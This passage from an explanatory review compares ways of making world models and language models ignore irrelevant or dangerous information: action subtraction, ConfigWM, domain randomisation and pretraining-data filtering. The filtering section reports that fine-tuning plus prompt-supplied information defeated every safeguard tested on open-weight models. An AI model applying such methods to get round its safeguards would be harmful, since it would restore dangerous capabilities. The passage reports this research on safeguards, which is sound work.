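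One experiment used a simulated grid of rooms with up to 60 added cells whose contents changed regardless of what the agent did. With 30 such cells, the model's predictions for different actions became almost identical. The subtraction was meant to address this problem, which is easy to miss because the training error kept improving. It didn't make the complete predictions more distinct, but it kept the agent's movement readable from the action channel, with an R² of 0.73, compared with zero without the subtraction.

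They also used the Atari game *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic. Probes could read the chicken's movement from the action channel with an R² of 0.80 to 0.88. They could not read the traffic there at all, but could read it from the full latent state with an R² of about 0.87. The traffic is a distractor only in the sense that the player can't control it. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back, so a planner that relied only on the action channel would miss the main danger in the game.

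The subtraction also works on models that are already trained. When Li and colleagues applied it to two existing systems, RePo and TIA, without retraining them, the R² for the action's effect rose from about zero to between 0.19 and 0.52. Researchers can therefore use the method to find out what a model has learned about actions with little compute.

The evidence that the subtraction improves behaviour is much weaker. In the grid of rooms, Li and colleagues' model reached its goals 92–93% of the time with distractors, compared with 57% for a standard predictor. They attribute this gain to splitting the prediction into two parts, not to the subtraction, and they could not reproduce it on larger control tasks. When the distractors moved with the agent's actions, as the dog does, the agent's movement could no longer be read from the channel, and success fell to 55–57% for every version they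 tested.

### Selecting an object with a sentence

None of these methods lets a user change what is relevant from one task to the next. If a robot has to move the red block now and the blue one later, the same image should produce a different latent state for each task. Shen, Chen and colleagues achieve this in *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) with ConfigWM, whose encoder receives a short description along with the image.

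To train the encoder, the researchers copied moving objects from some recordings, changed their colours and pasted them into others. Each original image had eight noisy versions, with one to eight distractors that looked and moved much like the real target. The encoder receives a noisy image and a phrase such as "red ball", and has to produce the latent state that DINOv2, an existing image encoder, computes for a clean image of the same moment. If the same noisy image is paired with "blue ball" instead, the clean image shows only the blue ball. The training set contained 57 million matched pairs across three environments.

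Shen and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on its latent states with an objective like LeWorldModel's. A planner tests action sequences in rollouts and prefers those that end closest to the latent state of a goal image.

In the first environment, a ball has to travel between two rooms. In the second, Push-T, the distractors are extra T-shaped blocks. In the third, a robot arm has to move a cube. The distractors there are complete scenes with other arms and cubes, arranged side by side, so the encoder has to pick out the right scene instead of one object in a cluttered scene.

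The baselines included LeWorldModel, two variants of it, and DINOv2-WM, which uses DINOv2 without a description. EB-JEPA was tested only on the two-room task. Each model was trained and tested with the same number of distractors. These are some of the success rates.

| Method | Two rooms, clean | Two rooms, 8 distractors | Push-T, clean | Push-T, 8 distractors | Cube, clean | Cube, 8 distractors |
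|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfigWM | 97.3% | 94.0% | 49.3% | 36.0% | 83.3% | 68.0% |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 40.7% | 81.3% | 6.0% | 80.7% | 52.7% |
| DINOv2-WM | 98.0% | 52.7% | 58.7% | 4.0% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Random actions | 30.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

With eight distractors, ConfigWM kept 83.8% of its clean-scene success on average, compared with 42.0% for the baselines. These averages don't account for how often random actions succeed, which matters most on the cube task. There, LeWorldModel kept 65% of its clean-scene success but did no better than random actions. ConfigWM kept 82%, but only about half of its lead over random actions. Its advantage is clearest in the two rooms, where distractors caused almost no loss of success. On Push-T, it also did far better with distractors, but LeWorldModel succeeded much more often in the clean scene.

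Training on distractors did not reliably help the baselines. In the two rooms, it raised DINOv2-WM's average success across all distraction levels from 47.2% to 69.5%, but lowered LeWorldModel's from 62.0% to 46.9%. One likely reason is that the goal images contained distractors too. A planner that compares whole latent states therefore searches for actions that also put the distractors where they appear in the goal image, which no action can do. The baselines also never received the description, so part of ConfigWM's lead comes from being told which object to move.

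The description controls the result. When Shen and colleagues named the wrong object, the average success rate with distractors present fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% for random actions. The user decides what is relevant, and the model has no safeguard against a wrong choice.

ConfigWM's main limitation is that it needs a clean version of each training scene. A simulator can easily supply one, but nobody can film the same moment in a real kitchen both with and without clutter. Shen and colleagues instead started with real images and used an image-editing model to add one or two irrelevant objects. Training with the original images as the clean targets made the added objects much harder to detect in the latent state, but barely changed how easy the important ones were to detect.

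This is a promising way around the problem, but the test was easier. The added objects were deliberately unlike the important ones, and no robot used the resulting encoder to plan. Any clutter already in the original image remains in the "clean" target, so training teaches the encoder to keep it. A vision-language model, not the user, selected the relevant objects in each image.

### Varying what should not matter

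Adding distractors to training is a form of *domain randomisation*, an older method in which a designer varies whatever the network should ignore. Roboticists adopted it in the 2010s because networks trained in simulators often failed on real robots, where colours, lighting and friction were slightly different. They varied these properties in the simulator instead of making it more realistic. With enough variation, the real world might look like one more version of the simulation.

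In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The images did not look realistic, but the network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube, while a program gradually widened the range of cube sizes, masses and friction. The real hand solved the cube about 60% of the time, but only 20% from the hardest starting positions. Varying friction and mass is still common in training robots in simulation.

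Varying a feature at random in training teaches a network to ignore it only if the feature doesn't affect the prediction target. Tobin's network had to output an object's position, which is the same whatever the object's texture, so remembering the texture couldn't reduce the error. A world model that has to reconstruct the image needs the texture, so varying it at random only gives the model more to store. A JEPA doesn't have to encode a moving distractor, but its objective doesn't prevent it from encoding one whose path is easy to predict. This helps to explain why adding distractors in training helped most of ConfigWM's baselines so little.

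Friction is different because it affects how the cube moves. A network with memory can estimate the friction from the first few turns and adjust to it, so varying friction during training teaches such a network to estimate it instead of ignoring it.

Randomisation can also break misleading links between features. Kang's video generators, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned blue balls into squares. Including balls and squares of every colour would have removed the link between colour and shape from the training data. But the designer has to think of the misleading link first, and guess how widely to vary each feature. Too narrow a range may leave out real-world conditions, while too wide a range means the network has to learn to handle conditions that never occur.

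### Leaving a subject out of the training text

A designer can also try to stop a model from learning about a topic at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models by removing text related to biological weapons before training. Anyone can download and modify their open-weight models, so a refusal added after training is easy to undo.

The filtering began with a list of suspicious terms, which another language model had compiled from a collection of relevant documents. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a second network, which restored those it classified as harmless. Running both stages added less than 1% to the computing needed for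 training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with and without the filters. They measured what the filtered models had lost using biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to complete an answer without comparing listed options. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes eliminate wrong answers without knowing the subject. Tests of general knowledge and language showed no apparent net loss outside biology.

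O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, whereas other researchers had usually undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred. The version of the paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026 also reports that further training on unrelated text taught the filtered models nothing new about the removed subject. The same training quickly disabled a competing safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal activity when the subject comes up.

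This is strong evidence that the knowledge was missing, not hidden. It doesn't rule out the knowledge returning with more training, since 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' original training data. The filtered models could also use the missing information when the prompt included it. None of the safeguards tested withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt.

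When Sun's group removed one ocean's strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data, those left in another ocean partly made up for the loss. A filter that misses closely related examples may therefore have little effect. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much data rather than too little, which makes sense for knowledge about weapons but would be a poor choice for a designer who needs the model to keep related knowledge.

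### When the judgement is wrong

A household robot could slip on a puddle because its designer decided that the floor's appearance was irrelevant. The seriousness of this mistake depends on the stage at which the method removes that information.

| Method | Who or what judges relevance | What happens to the puddle | How to correct the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskLAM | whoever marks the agent | stays in the input, but errors there don't count | enlarge the mask and retrain |
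| TaskSense | a rule that favours clues to the last action | may be dark before it reaches the encoder | change the rule and retrain |
| Dueling World Models | whatever differs between actions | leaves the action channel but not the full prediction | use the full prediction |
| ConfigWM | the person who writes the description | disappears unless the description includes it | change the description |
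| Domain randomisation | whoever chooses what to vary | seems to have no effect on grip | link shine to grip and retrain |
| Filtering | whoever writes the filter | never appears in training | restore the examples and retrain |

The subtraction is the easiest to reverse because it discards nothing permanently. Changing ConfigWM's description is just as quick, but it works only if the encoder has learned what the words refer to. In the simulated environments, Shen's encoders learned to select objects by colour, so a request to watch for wet floors would probably have no effect.

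Domain randomisation can mislead a model, which can be worse than leaving it uninformed. If a simulator varies the shine of floors at random but always gives them the same grip, the network learns that shine is unrelated to grip. A network that had never been trained on shiny floors might instead respond to one as unusual.

Filtering training data is hard to reverse, which is a drawback in a household robot but the purpose in a model that should know nothing about weapons. Whether supplying the missing information later helps can depend on the type of model. A filtered language model could use the missing facts when they were included in its prompt, but the weather model FourCastNet still made inaccurate forecasts when it started from one of the strong storms missing from its training data.

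The usual training scores may not reveal these mistakes. MaskLAM's error is measured only inside the mask, so it would stay the same if a cup outside the mask fell off a table. Li's predictors improved on their training objective while their predictions for different actions became almost identical. To find such a mistake, the designer has to test the model on cases where the supposedly irrelevant thing changes the outcome, for example by driving the robot through puddles.
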